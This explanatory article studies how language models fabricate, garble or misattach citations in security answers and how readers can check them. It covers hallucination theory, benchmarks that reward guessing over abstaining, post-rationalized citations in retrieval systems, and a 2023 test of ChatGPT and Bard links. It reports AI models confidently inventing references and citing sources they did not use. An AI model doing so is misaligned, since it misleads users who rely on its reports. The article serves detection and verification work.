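# Fabricated and irrelevant citations in language-model answers about technical security, and how to detect them

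## What a citation does in a security answer, and how it can fail

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answer computer security questions from home users and professionals. Their answers often cite sources such as research papers, numbered standards, records of known software flaws and manufacturers' web pages. Some of these sources do not exist. Others are real but cover a different subject or do not fully support the model's claim.

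A citation links a claim to a source. A reference is the entry that identifies the source, such as a title with authors, a link, or a document number. A citation can fail even when its reference is completely accurate, because the source may not support the claim.

### Why security claims lean on sources

A reader can check the claim that a command lists the files in a folder by running the command, but has no such test for the claim that a messaging app is secure. Herley (2016) explained in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that a successful attack can show that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that an arbitrary system is secure. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, made the same point in an IEEE interview, *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime’s Impact and Cybersecurity’s Effectiveness*, saying that nobody can be sure a system will withstand future attacks.

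The asymmetry also makes bad advice hard to correct. As Herley puts it, "once we go wrong we stay wrong". If no test can establish that a system is secure, no test can establish that a given precaution was unnecessary either. A company that adopts a burdensome password rule because of a fabricated standard will probably never discover the fabrication through experience.

Engineers therefore work with assurance, which is a reasoned claim, backed by evidence, that a system meets a security requirement. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" in such a claim. The full written version is an assurance case, which NIST's *assurance case* glossary entry defines as containing the claim, the argument, the evidence and the assumptions. People most easily overlook the argument, which *Software Assurance Using Structured Assurance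 Case Models*, a 2010 article, describes as the explanation of how the evidence supports the claim.

A chatbot's sentence with a citation is an incomplete assurance case. It gives a claim and a pointer to some evidence, but the reader has to reconstruct the argument connecting them and find out which assumptions the model omitted.

### The sources, and where to look them up

Six kinds of source turn up in security answers.

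- Research papers come from journals and conferences, usually after review by other researchers, though many appear first as unreviewed preprints. Ali and Elawady (2026), in *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations*, name Crossref, DBLP, arXiv, PubMed and Google Scholar as places to look for them.
- RFCs ("Requests for Comments") are the numbered specifications of the internet. Most come from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open standards body, and the RFC Editor publishes them and runs a search page for the whole series. An Internet-Draft looks much like an RFC, but anyone may submit one and it has no standing as a standard.
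- NIST and ISO standards set out requirements and controls. NIST issues Federal Information Processing Standards, the Special Publication 800 series and interagency reports, all free on its website. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, keeps a public catalogue but sells most of the texts, so a reader can often confirm that an ISO standard exists without being able to read the clause in question.
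- CVE records each describe one publicly disclosed software vulnerability, under a CVE number of the form CVE-year-number. Organisations around the world that act as numbering authorities assign the numbers, and the non-profit MITRE Corporation maintains the infrastructure for the CVE Program, whose website has the full list. A record holds a short description and some links, but no severity score and no fix, as the CVE Program's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain. For those, people turn to NIST's *National Vulnerability Database*. Since April 2026 NIST has added such detail only to vulnerabilities that meet its priority criteria, MeriTalk reported, and it lists the rest without further analysis.
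- CWE entries describe classes of weakness and not individual flaws. CWE-89, for instance, is SQL injection, in which an attacker smuggles database commands into an input field. MITRE maintains this list too, and publishes it online.
- Vendor pages are the advisories, manuals and support articles of the companies that make the products. They have no common catalogue, and a company can rewrite or delete one at any time. Li, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Source or It Didn't Happen*, put blog posts, code repositories and similar web sources in a category of their own, because bibliographic indexes cannot confirm that they exist.

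Each of these kinds of source is only a partial substitute for a test that the reader cannot run. A specification, for example, defines what a conforming product must do, but it doesn't show whether a particular company's server conforms.

### One claim, five faulty citations

A security answer might claim that "every TLS 1.3 connection has forward secrecy". TLS (Transport Layer Security) is a protocol that encrypts traffic between a browser and a website, and 1.3 is its current version. Each connection opens with a handshake, in which the two sides agree on a session key for that connection alone. Forward secrecy means that an attacker who steals a long-term key after the handshake cannot work out the session key, as long as the two sides have erased it.

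This property usually comes from a Diffie–Hellman exchange with temporary secrets. The client picks a secret number *a* and sends *g^a*, and the server picks *b* and sends *g^b*. Both can now compute *g^(ab)*, but an eavesdropper who has seen both messages cannot. The server uses its long-term key only to sign the exchange, which proves its identity. Once both sides have discarded *a*, *b* and the session key, someone who steals the long-term key cannot decrypt previously recorded traffic. Older versions of TLS also let the client encrypt its secret under the server's long-term key, so anyone who stole that key could decrypt every recorded session that used this method.

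An expert can capture a TLS 1.3 handshake and see which kind of key exchange the two sides agreed on, but no capture shows whether the server erased its keys afterwards. A model's claim that the server erased them therefore needs a source, and the citation can fail in five ways.

The reference may be fabricated, meaning its source does not exist. An example is "Brandt and Oyelaran, *Universal Forward Secrecy in TLS 1.3*, 2019, pp. 1121–1136", an imaginary paper with a believable title and length.

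A garbled reference leads to a real source but has the wrong authors, number, date or link. For example, RFC 8446, *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2018), was the specification of TLS 1.3 for eight years. The citation "RFC 8446, Dierks and Rescorla, 2008" has the right number but the names and year from the TLS 1.2 specification. People also garble references. Microsoft's own page for Herley's article, *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*, lists it in the proceedings of a 2005 symposium on programming languages, but Herley published it in 2016 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

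An irrelevant citation points to a real source on a different subject. For example, an answer might cite RFC 8996, the IETF's *Deprecating TLS 1.0 and TLS 1.1*, to support a claim about some other aspect of TLS. A reader who glances at the title may well accept the citation because the RFC is about TLS, even though it deals with retiring two old versions.

The citation is unsupported if the source is real and on the right subject but does not establish the claim, or contradicts it. RFC 8446 is worth examining as an example because it is the source a careful person would choose.

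An outdated citation points to a real source that once supported the claim but that its publisher has since replaced or withdrawn. RFC 8446 can also illustrate this, but only for a weaker claim, because it never supported the word "every".

### The trouble with "every"

In section 1.2 of RFC 8446, Rescorla lists the main changes from TLS 1.2, including that "all public-key based key exchange mechanisms now provide forward secrecy". The model's claim is almost exactly the same but omits "public-key based", and so omits an exception. TLS 1.3 also lets two sides that already share a secret, usually one left over from an earlier connection, start from that pre-shared key. The application data keeps forward secrecy if they combine the key with a new Diffie–Hellman exchange, but loses it if they use the key alone, as Rescorla explains in section 2.2. Appendix E.1, which defines forward secrecy,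 repeats the exception and names the mode, "psk_ke".

Early data is the other exception. A client that holds a pre-shared key may save a round trip by sending data in its first message. It encrypts that data only with keys derived from the pre-shared key, so according to section 2.3 the data is not forward secret, even if the rest of the connection is.

Appendix E.1 also attaches a condition to the Diffie–Hellman case. The resulting keys are forward secret if both sides generate fresh Diffie–Hellman keys for each connection, but RFC 8446 did not forbid a server from reusing its own.

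How much this matters depends on who is asking. Preuß Mattsson (2023), in *NULL Encryption and Key Exchange Without Forward Secrecy are Discouraged*, complained that TLS 1.3 permits the pre-shared-key-only mode, and noted that BoringSSL, the encryption library in Google's Chrome browser, leaves it out. He also wrote that some companies in 3GPP, the body that sets mobile-network standards, had been unwilling to advise against the mode. His document is an Internet-Draft by one engineer at Ericsson, so it is evidence that specialists disagree, not of an IETF decision. The model's claim is close to the truth for a Chrome user, but it could be wrong about entire connections for someone who configures network equipment.

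RFC 8446 does support the narrower claim that TLS 1.3 connections have forward secrecy, except for early data, if they use a public-key exchange with fresh keys. A model could cite it for that as the current standard until 11 July 2026, when RFC Editor's *RFC 9846 on The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* announced its replacement. The new text, Rescorla's revision of *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, keeps the version number and most of the content, including both limits on forward secrecy.

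The narrower claim is therefore as true as before, but its citation is out of date. Someone who works from the old text will miss several changes. RFC 9846 forbids the reuse of key shares between connections, and its definition of forward secrecy requires both sides to erase the session key and everything from which an attacker could rebuild it. Rescorla now writes that the protocol does not guarantee forward secrecy for early data, and that any forward secrecy there depends on how the server behaves, which the client cannot see.

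The section numbers also changed. The definition in Appendix E.1 moved to Appendix F.1, and the new E.1 is about connecting to older servers. A model that updates the document number but keeps the old appendix number introduces a new error. The date is also easy to get wrong, because a pre-publication copy from the IETF (2026) working group is dated May 2026, two months before the RFC came out. The document's history, IETF's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (2026), shows an errata tag from 27 July, so a careful reader would also check the reported errors.

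### Does the source exist, and does it support the claim?

An existence check tests whether a reference matches a real source in a catalogue or on the web. For an RFC, this means typing the number into the RFC Editor's search page and comparing the title, author and date with those in the reference. A support check tests whether the source establishes the claim, so somebody has to open the document, find the passage and compare it with the claim word by word. In the TLS example, the existence check takes a minute, but the support check requires a reader who notices what "public-key based" leaves out.

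| Failure | Existence check | Support check |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated reference | Fails: no record matches | Impossible, as there is nothing to read |
| Garbled reference | Finds a near match; a comparison of the details shows the error | May pass once the checker has the right document |
| Irrelevant citation | Passes | Fails, often on the title or summary alone |
| Unsupported citation | Passes | Fails, sometimes only after a reading of the full text |
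| Outdated citation | Passes; the catalogue's status line gives the replacement | Can pass on the old text |

Both checks are a little less clear-cut than they appear in the table. A missing record does not prove fabrication. Ali and Elawady warn that gaps in the indexes produce false alarms, and they want a person to review whatever a checker flags. A CVE number can also exist without any published details, because numbering authorities reserve numbers in advance.

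Researchers also define these failures differently. Ali and Elawady use "fabrication" for three levels of fault: references that do not exist, references with wrong details, and real papers that do not support the claim. Li and colleagues count a citation to a real paper as "hallucinated" if even one field, such as the year, is wrong. Before comparing published rates, a reader needs to check which failures each study counted.

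A detailed reference can look well founded even when a language model wrote it without consulting the source. People rarely know an appendix number unless they have opened the document, so when a human author cites "RFC 8446, Appendix E.1" rather than "the TLS standard", the detail is often a fair reason for more trust. A language model can write the number as easily as any other word, whether or not it has access to the text (the next section explains how). A DOI, the permanent identifier of a published article, is no harder to write. For the journal that printed Herley's article, it consists of a fixed prefix, the journal's initials and ten digits, and any ten digits will look right.

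Extra detail gives a reference more ways to be wrong. Suppose a model names the right document 80 times in 100, and in 70% of those cases also gives the right section. The full reference is then correct only 56 times in 100, although it looks more trustworthy than the title alone. A model that has just retrieved the document and copies the section number from it should do better, but the printed reference looks the same either way. The detail does make a reference quicker to check. A reader sent to Appendix E.1 of RFC 9846 will find a passage about older servers and know at once that something is wrong. If the reference said only "the TLS standard", the reader would have 137 pages to search.

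## Why a language model writes a reference it cannot support

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the question and everything it has written so far. The program picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The model writes references in the same way as the rest of its answer. Unless it has a search tool, it cannot look up a title before writing it.

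Pretraining and post-training both contribute to invented references. In pretraining, the model learns the probabilities by predicting the next token across a huge collection of text. Post-training, the set of stages that follow, turns the model into an assistant that answers questions and sometimes declines to.

### An easy format filled with arbitrary facts

The structure of the reference "Rescorla, *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, RFC 8446, 2018" is easy to predict, because bibliographies usually put the author before the title and a number nearly always follows the letters "RFC". But no rule leads from the subject of TLS 1.3 to 8446 rather than 8447, so a model can reliably write the right digits only if its training text contained them often enough.

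A model will probably get RFC 8446 right because it is famous. For an obscure document, the probability spreads over many numbers, none of them likely, but the program still picks one. The reader sees four digits in both cases and cannot tell whether the model gave them a probability of 98% or 2%. Models can also follow instructions about the format while getting the content wrong. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) found in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* that older models kept almost perfectly to a required range of years while fewer of their references matched real works.

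The same process explains why invented references often combine real names. Suppose a model's training text connects TLS with twelve authors, six conferences and ten years. That makes 720 possible combinations, but the twelve authors may have published only forty papers on the subject. Each part of a false combination is plausible given the parts before it, because an author's name appears near the topic many times in the training text but next to a particular title perhaps twice.

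For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of Adam Kalai's own doctoral dissertation. It is *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning*, which he submitted at Carnegie Mellon University in 2001. ChatGPT gave the right university but the wrong year, 2002, and the wrong title, "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning". DeepSeek gave a thesis on algebraic methods at Harvard in 2005, and Llama gave one on learning and playing games at MIT in 2007. All three titles suit a machine-learning researcher, and the universities are real.

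Repeating a question can show that a model spreads probability over several answers. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all of them wrong.

### Generating is at least as hard as classifying

Kalai and colleagues trace a language model's errors to the goal of pretraining, which is to match the statistics of a body of text. They show that a model trained towards that goal will produce falsehoods even if the text contains none. They reject the explanation that the errors come from writing one word at a time, which forces a model that has begun "Adam Kalai was born on" to continue, because people also speak one word at a time.

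Their proof compares writing with an easier task. Take a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training distribution and half drawn at random from the plausible false ones, and sort them into valid and invalid. Any language model can do this sorting. If *E* is the set of plausible errors and |*E*| is their number, a statement counts as valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|. The theorem then links the two error rates:

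error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

Here |*V*| is the number of valid statements, and *δ* measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the real frequencies at that one threshold. A model with a small *δ* is calibrated in this limited sense.

The factor of two comes from two kinds of sorting mistake. A false statement above the threshold adds 1/(2|*E*|) to the sorting error, because false statements make up half the pile. But the model writes that statement with a probability above 1/|*E*|, which is at least twice as much. The other kind of mistake is a true statement below the threshold. A calibrated model puts about as much total probability below the threshold as the real distribution does. The true statements there account for only a little of it, at most |*V*|/|*E*|, so the rest falls on false ones. If a model sorts 10% of the pile wrongly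 and the two correction terms are small, at least about 20% of what it writes will be false.

A classifier can learn spelling from examples because spelling has patterns, but if a person doesn't appear in the training text, it has no way to distinguish their birthday from the 364 wrong dates.

### Facts that appear once

For facts without a pattern, Kalai and colleagues derive a more concrete lower bound on the rate of false answers, which is roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. The bound rests on an estimate by Alan Turing. If a fifth of the people in a large stack of obituaries appear only once, the chance that the next obituary concerns someone new is also about a fifth. The share of facts seen once therefore estimates the share the model has never seen and has to guess. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays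 wrong.

The full formula subtracts three terms from that share: 2/|*E*|, the miscalibration *δ*, and (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N*, where *N* is the number of training examples. With 100 million examples and 364 wrong dates per person, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 18%, less *δ*. With one million examples it falls below 8%, so the bound is useful only for very large training sets.

The result also depends on several assumptions. The correct answers must be random and independent of each other, there must be only one way to state each fact, and the questions must come from the same distribution as the training text. The training text must also be free of errors, although in practice errors should only make the problem worse. The result holds for a calibrated pretrained model and does not limit a model that has learned in post-training to say "I don't know".

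References to publications do not fit the bound neatly. Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), a forerunner of the theorem, opened with non-existent article titles as its example of false output. But in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the *Nature* version of the argument, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues concede that most papers appear repeatedly, on authors' web pages, in CVs and in other papers' bibliographies. Few papers should therefore be one-off facts, yet models have invented references at a high rate.

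They suggest that models may get references wrong because neural networks store such facts poorly. A network blends similar entries, whereas a database filled from the same training text would return each title exactly. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. The bound may fit some security references better than it fits papers, because facts about them could well appear in the training text once or never. Few people write down that a definition is in Appendix F.1 of an RFC, or repeat the CVE number of a flaw in a little-used plug-in.

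### Why guessing pays

Post-training could teach a model to leave out a reference it is unsure of. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks, the tests developers use to compare models, discourage this. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined in 2025, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave some.

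"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes a penalty for wrong answers, stated in each question. If a correct answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0, a wrong answer must lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points to make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of *t*. A model with confidence *p* then has an expected score of *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points (the 2025 preprint misprints it as 2, but the *Nature* version is correct). At a confidence of 0.5, the expected score is 0.5 − 0.5 × 3 = −1, so the model should abstain.

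| Confidence | No penalty (*t* = 0) | Penalty 1 (*t* = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (*t* = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (*t* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 | −8.00 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | −1.00 | −4.00 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The rule also applies to how much detail a model should give. The hypothetical model in the previous section names the right document 80% of the time but gets both the document and the section right only 56% of the time. With a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, giving the title alone has an expected score of 0.2, and adding the section number lowers it to −0.76. The model should cite the document and leave the section out. With no penalty, a model scores better on a test that asks for the section if it guesses one than if it leaves it out.

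Human ratings may have the same effect. In one common form of post-training, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so the training rewards confidence whether or not the answer is correct. Kalai and colleagues, however, list this kind of training among the methods that have reduced false statements. Both can be true, since training can remove common misconceptions and still leave a model too sure about details.

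The *Nature* article tests the scoring argument on four leading models of late 2025, using SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Kalai and colleagues added a safeguard in which the model answers twice, judges whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they do not. The percentages below follow from their rounded scores and may be off by a point.

| Model | Right / wrong / no answer | With the safeguard |
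|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 / 28 / 1 | 61 / 9 / 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 / 44 / 7 | 42 / 14 / 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 / 47 / 4 | 36 / 15 / 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 / 30 / 33 | 34 / 20 / 46 |

SimpleQA asks about obscure matters, such as the years in which a nineteenth-century Mexican politician was vice president, so these error rates don't apply to everyday questions. They still show the incentive, because the safeguard removed about two thirds of GPT-5's wrong answers but would have lowered its score from 49 to 42 on a leaderboard that counts only right answers.

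Stating the penalty in the question raised GPT-5's score without the safeguard from 0.05 to 0.18 when the penalty was 1. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models still scored below zero when the question stated the penalty, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have scored higher.

OpenAI's published guidance ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. By that standard, a missing reference is better than an invented one. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom did the work at OpenAI, call the ranking vague because it doesn't specify how much worse a wrong answer is. That amount determines whether a safeguard is worthwhile. In the GPT-5 figures, the safeguard gave up 7 right answers in every 100 questions to avoid 30 wrong ones, which is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least a quarter as much harm as a right answer does good. An engineer who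 configures a server from an invented requirement would probably put the harm much higher.

### A familiar name can switch off "I don't know"

The scoring argument explains why a model might guess too often, but not why it declines one question and invents an answer to the next. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic looked for the cause inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. They broke the network's internal activity into features, which are patterns that become active when the model processes a particular concept, and traced which features strengthened or weakened others.

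The researchers asked the model which sport Michael Batkin plays. It replied that it could find no definitive record of a sports figure by that name. This reply came from a group of "can't answer" features, which appeared to be active by default in any conversation with a user. When they asked about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model replied "Basketball".

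The researchers then switched on the "known answer" features during the Batkin question, and the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they weakened those features during the Jordan question, the model sometimes produced words that suggested uncertainty. So the features helped to cause the behaviour.

In one of their cases, the researchers asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher, and it answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". The paper is real and famous, but Karpathy did not write it, so this was a garbled reference. For Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, the model answered that it could not confidently name a paper. Karpathy's name had weakly activated the "known" features even though the model had no reliable answer. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough,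 the model declined to name a paper for Karpathy too. When they activated the same features for Batson, the model invented a paper.

This suggests that whether the model abstains depends on whether it recognises the name, which is a poor guide to whether it can supply the particular fact. However, the evidence comes from a handful of prompts on one model. The researchers had to push the features well beyond their normal range, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question. They concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

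Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar directions in language models with a different tool, the sparse autoencoder, so the result is less likely to be a quirk of Claude. The Anthropic examples concerned people. If familiar institutions have the same effect, then NIST, which appears throughout the training text, would be the sort of name to prompt a confident answer about a control the model cannot recall.

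Figures on abstention fit this account, though they don't prove it. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on 200 invented species of microbe and explicitly allowed them to reply "NA". About a third of the replies assigned the species to a category anyway, with rates ranging from 0.5% for the best model to 92% for the worst. GPT-5 correctly declined 97.5% of the time, but it answered 93% of the SimpleQA questions and got nearly half of those answers wrong. A model has nothing to recognise in an invented species, whereas a SimpleQA question typically asks for a detail about a real person or event that it names. However, the SimpleQA prompt did not offer "NA" as an option, which may explain some of the gap.

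### References added after the answer

With retrieval, a program searches the web or a document collection and adds what it finds to the model's input. The model can then copy a title or number instead of recalling it. This greatly reduces the need to fabricate references, but the answer may still not come from the document it cites.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) describes several designs for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), or answering with retrieval. In some systems, the model writes the whole answer first and the program then searches for a source to attach to each statement, so the reference cannot show where the answer came from. In others, the model reads the documents and writes the answer and its references together. The answer may then come from the documents, or the model may answer from memory and attach whichever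 document seems to match, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. They call a citation correct if the source supports the statement, and faithful if the source also helped to produce it.

A model that states from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany might cite a page that says so, which is a correct but unfaithful citation. Or it might cite a page about Berlin's nightlife because the word "Berlin" appears there, which is an unsupported or even irrelevant citation. A reader who doesn't open the page can't tell which kind of citation it is.

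Wallat and colleagues measured this with Command R+, a model Cohere had trained specifically to cite documents. They copied a few words from the model's answer into a document that did not support the answer, then ran the question again. When the earlier statement reappeared, the model cited the altered document up to 57% of the time.

That figure is now out of date, and later work with tighter controls has found lower ones. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, ran a similar test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and subtracted the cases in which the model would have cited the document anyway. In one example, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited a passage about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added four words of that answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited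 the plot summary, although the Ledger passage was still available.

This happened for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of statements on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on web pages. Because the words were planted, these figures show how easily a superficial match can change a reference, not how often references are bad in ordinary use.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct final answers. The agents were no more faithful in their citations than the original model, and one was slightly worse. The test could have missed a change of a few percentage points, but not a large improvement. As with the benchmarks, the reward depended only on the answer, so nothing in the training favoured faithful citations.

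In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a fact, usually a date, with a false one everywhere it appeared in the retrieved passages, then asked the question again. A model that still gave the original fact must have used its memory. Six small open models answered from memory in 1.2% to 15.7% of the cases that gave a clear result. Among the four larger models, 89% to 100% of those answers included a reference, even though every passage contradicted them.

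The rate depended on how far the false date was from the true one. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it was 4.6% when the dates were two to five years apart and 16.3% when they were more than a century apart. The lower figure probably applies better to security documents, where a new edition tends to differ from the old one in small ways. This is one way a model could end up citing RFC 9846 with the old appendix number.

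In about a quarter of cases, the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, gave a more useful answer that included both dates and a warning that the source looked wrong. Abbas and colleagues ran a standard program for checking whether a passage supports a statement, and it did no better than chance at telling whether an answer came from memory or from the passages.

### Wrong papers and altered names

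Retrieval can also return the wrong document before the model writes anything. Szeider (2026), in *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, measured this error together with copying errors. He took 104 real computer science papers, described each loosely, as in "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025", and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce the full reference. He ran the experiment three times.

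With ordinary web search, 28.2% of the references were perfect. In 18.6% of cases the model returned a different paper from the intended one, and in 30.1% it found nothing. Another 6.7% had false details. The model changed the unfamiliar name "Ma'mon Abu Hammad" to "Manal Abu Hammad" and made up page numbers when it could not find them. These errors arise because the model still generates text token by token after searching for the paper, and a common name is a likelier continuation than a rare one.

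Szeider then connected the model to DBLP, the computer science bibliography. The false details disappeared, but when the model typed out the records itself, 36.5% of them lacked details such as a DOI or page numbers. In the last version, the model only chose a record, and a separate program copied it from the database into a file. Perfect references rose to 82.7%, with no false or missing details. The share of wrong papers stayed at 15.7%, because the descriptions were often too vague to identify a single paper. All of those wrong references would pass an existence check. Even the right record can mislead if its contents are wrong, which matters especially for vulnerability databases.

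### Will better calibration or search end the problem?

There is good reason to expect improvement. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper for general readers, says that false statements are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. Kalai and colleagues describe a trivial system that never invents anything because it answers a fixed list of questions from a database and replies "I don't know" to all others. They also report that false statements have become much rarer since the early models. Szeider's best version shows that software can prevent false details in a reference altogether, as long as the model never writes the reference itself.

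A pretrained model is already roughly calibrated in the sense of the theorem, which means that it spreads its guesses in proportion to what is likely. This is why it produces falsehoods, since a model that never errs has to depart from those proportions. A different kind of calibration, which Kalai and colleagues call behavioural calibration, would help. Under it, a model answers if its chance of being right exceeds a stated threshold and otherwise abstains. The negative scores on SimpleQA show that the leading models of late 2025 did not yet do this well. Developers choose models partly by their benchmark scores, so a technique that cuts errors but also loses a few right answers can seem to make a model worse.

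Giving a model search does not remove its incentive to guess. OpenAI expects that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer however well a model searches. For example, a user may ask which standard requires passwords to change every 45 days when no standard does. The search finds no suitable source, but a model whose training rewarded guesses may still cite the closest document.

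Both remedies also work better against citations of nonexistent documents than against citations of real documents that don't support the claim. A model's confidence that a document exists could be well calibrated even if its confidence that the document supports a claim is not. For example, a model could be almost certain, and right, that RFC 9846 is the current TLS 1.3 specification, and still wrongly cite it for the claim that every TLS 1.3 connection has forward secrecy.

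## Links offered with security advice: a 2023 test of ChatGPT and Bard

In March 2023, ChatGPT generated links without access to the web, while Bard, the Google chatbot later renamed Gemini, had web access. In *Can Large Language Models Provide Security & Privacy Advice?*, Chen, Arunasalam and Celik (2023) gave both chatbots the same false claims and checked the links in their answers. ChatGPT's links were mostly dead, while Bard's mostly worked but often led to pages on other subjects.

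### 122 false claims

The claims were misconceptions that earlier researchers had found among the public. Chen and colleagues combined 14 topics with four phrases such as "folk model" and "user perception", ran the 56 resulting searches on Google Scholar and collected about 400 publications. These yielded about 500 misconceptions, or 122 without duplicates. They fall into six categories: blockchain (25), connected devices (17), law (14), malware and device security (21), privacy tools (25) and web security (20). One misconception is that websites using HTTPS, the encrypted version of the web's protocol, are trustworthy. Another is that a website cannot harm a visitor who downloads nothing.

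Each question began "I've heard of this claim", stated the claim, and ended "Is it true?" The researchers queried ChatGPT (the model gpt-3.5-turbo) through its API. They typed the questions into Bard's web page and cleared the history each time. They asked about each claim once, then four more times in the same words. They also used software to paraphrase the claims, chose four good paraphrases of each by hand, and asked about those.

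Two of the researchers independently labelled each answer as negating the claim, supporting it, partially supporting it, taking no position or missing the point. Since all the claims were false, only answers that negated them counted as correct.

When asked about each claim once, ChatGPT supported 16.4% of the claims and Bard 26.2%, an average of 21.3%. When the questions were repeated, a claim counted as an error if any of the five answers supported it. By this rule, ChatGPT's error rate was 27.0% and Bard's 30.3%. With paraphrased questions, the rates were 33.6% and 39.3%. The paper gives the average of these four rates, 32.6%, as the error rate for repeated and paraphrased questions.

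The rule accounts for some of the increase, because five answers offer more chances to be wrong than one. But if each answer had an independent 16.4% chance of being wrong, ChatGPT would have supported 59% of the false claims at least once. It supported 27%, which means that the errors clustered on the same claims and a user who asked again would often have received the same wrong answer. On the first attempt, ChatGPT supported six of the 14 legal claims but only one of the 21 about malware.

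A chatbot that answered "no" to every question would have scored 100%, so the test didn't measure how often ChatGPT or Bard would have rejected sound advice.

### Dead links and irrelevant ones

After the repeated questions, Chen and colleagues asked, "Can you provide the URLs of your source?" ChatGPT gave 946 links for 108 of the claims and none for the other 14. Bard always refused the request, but some of its original answers had included a "Source" section, which gave 66 links for 29 claims.

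The counts below follow from the published percentages.

| | ChatGPT | Bard |
|---|---|---|
| All links | 946 | 66 |
| Invalid: neither live nor archived | 640 (67.7%) | 14 (21.2%) |
| Valid: live or archived | 306 (32.3%) | 52 (78.8%) |
| Valid and on the claim's subject | 250 | 29 |
| Valid, about another security subject | 18 | 14 |
| Valid, not about security at all | 38 | 9 |

Chen and colleagues call the last two rows unrelated. Together they make up 18.3% of ChatGPT's valid links and 44.2% of Bard's. To find the share of all links that were both valid and related, multiply the two rates:

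ChatGPT: 0.323 × 0.817 ≈ 26%

Bard: 0.788 × 0.558 ≈ 44%

Bard's links were therefore more likely to be useful, although fewer than half of them were. About 6% of ChatGPT's links and 35% of Bard's were valid but unrelated.

Chen and colleagues attribute Bard's lower rate of invalid links to its web access, but they don't explain why so many of its links were irrelevant. One likely reason is that they checked only working links for relevance. A model without search will mostly get an address right if the page is well known, and such an address often contains words that name its subject. Excluding invalid links therefore removed ChatGPT's worse guesses and left a small group of mostly relevant links.

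The other reason is how Bard chose its links. According to Google's help page, quoted in Search Engine Land's *Google explains why Bard rarely lists citations and links to content creators*, Bard cites a page when it "directly quotes at length" from that page. A link chosen this way shows that the answer's wording matched the page's, but a general sentence about encryption can appear on a page about almost anything.

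The comparison is also uneven because ChatGPT supplied links on request, while Bard added them unasked, for only about a quarter of the claims and none of those on blockchain or connected devices. Bard's 44.2% is based on just 52 valid links, so its margin of error is at least 13 percentage points either way.

### What a link check can miss

Chen and colleagues checked the links in three steps. These steps would work equally well on a published document, such as the EU cybersecurity agency's 2025 reports, which contained false links.

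1. A program requests the address. If the server responds without an error, the link is valid.
2. If the request fails, the program asks the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, whether it ever saved a copy. If it did, the link still counts as valid, because the page once existed. If not, the link is invalid.
3. A person opens each valid page and judges whether it is on the subject of the claim.

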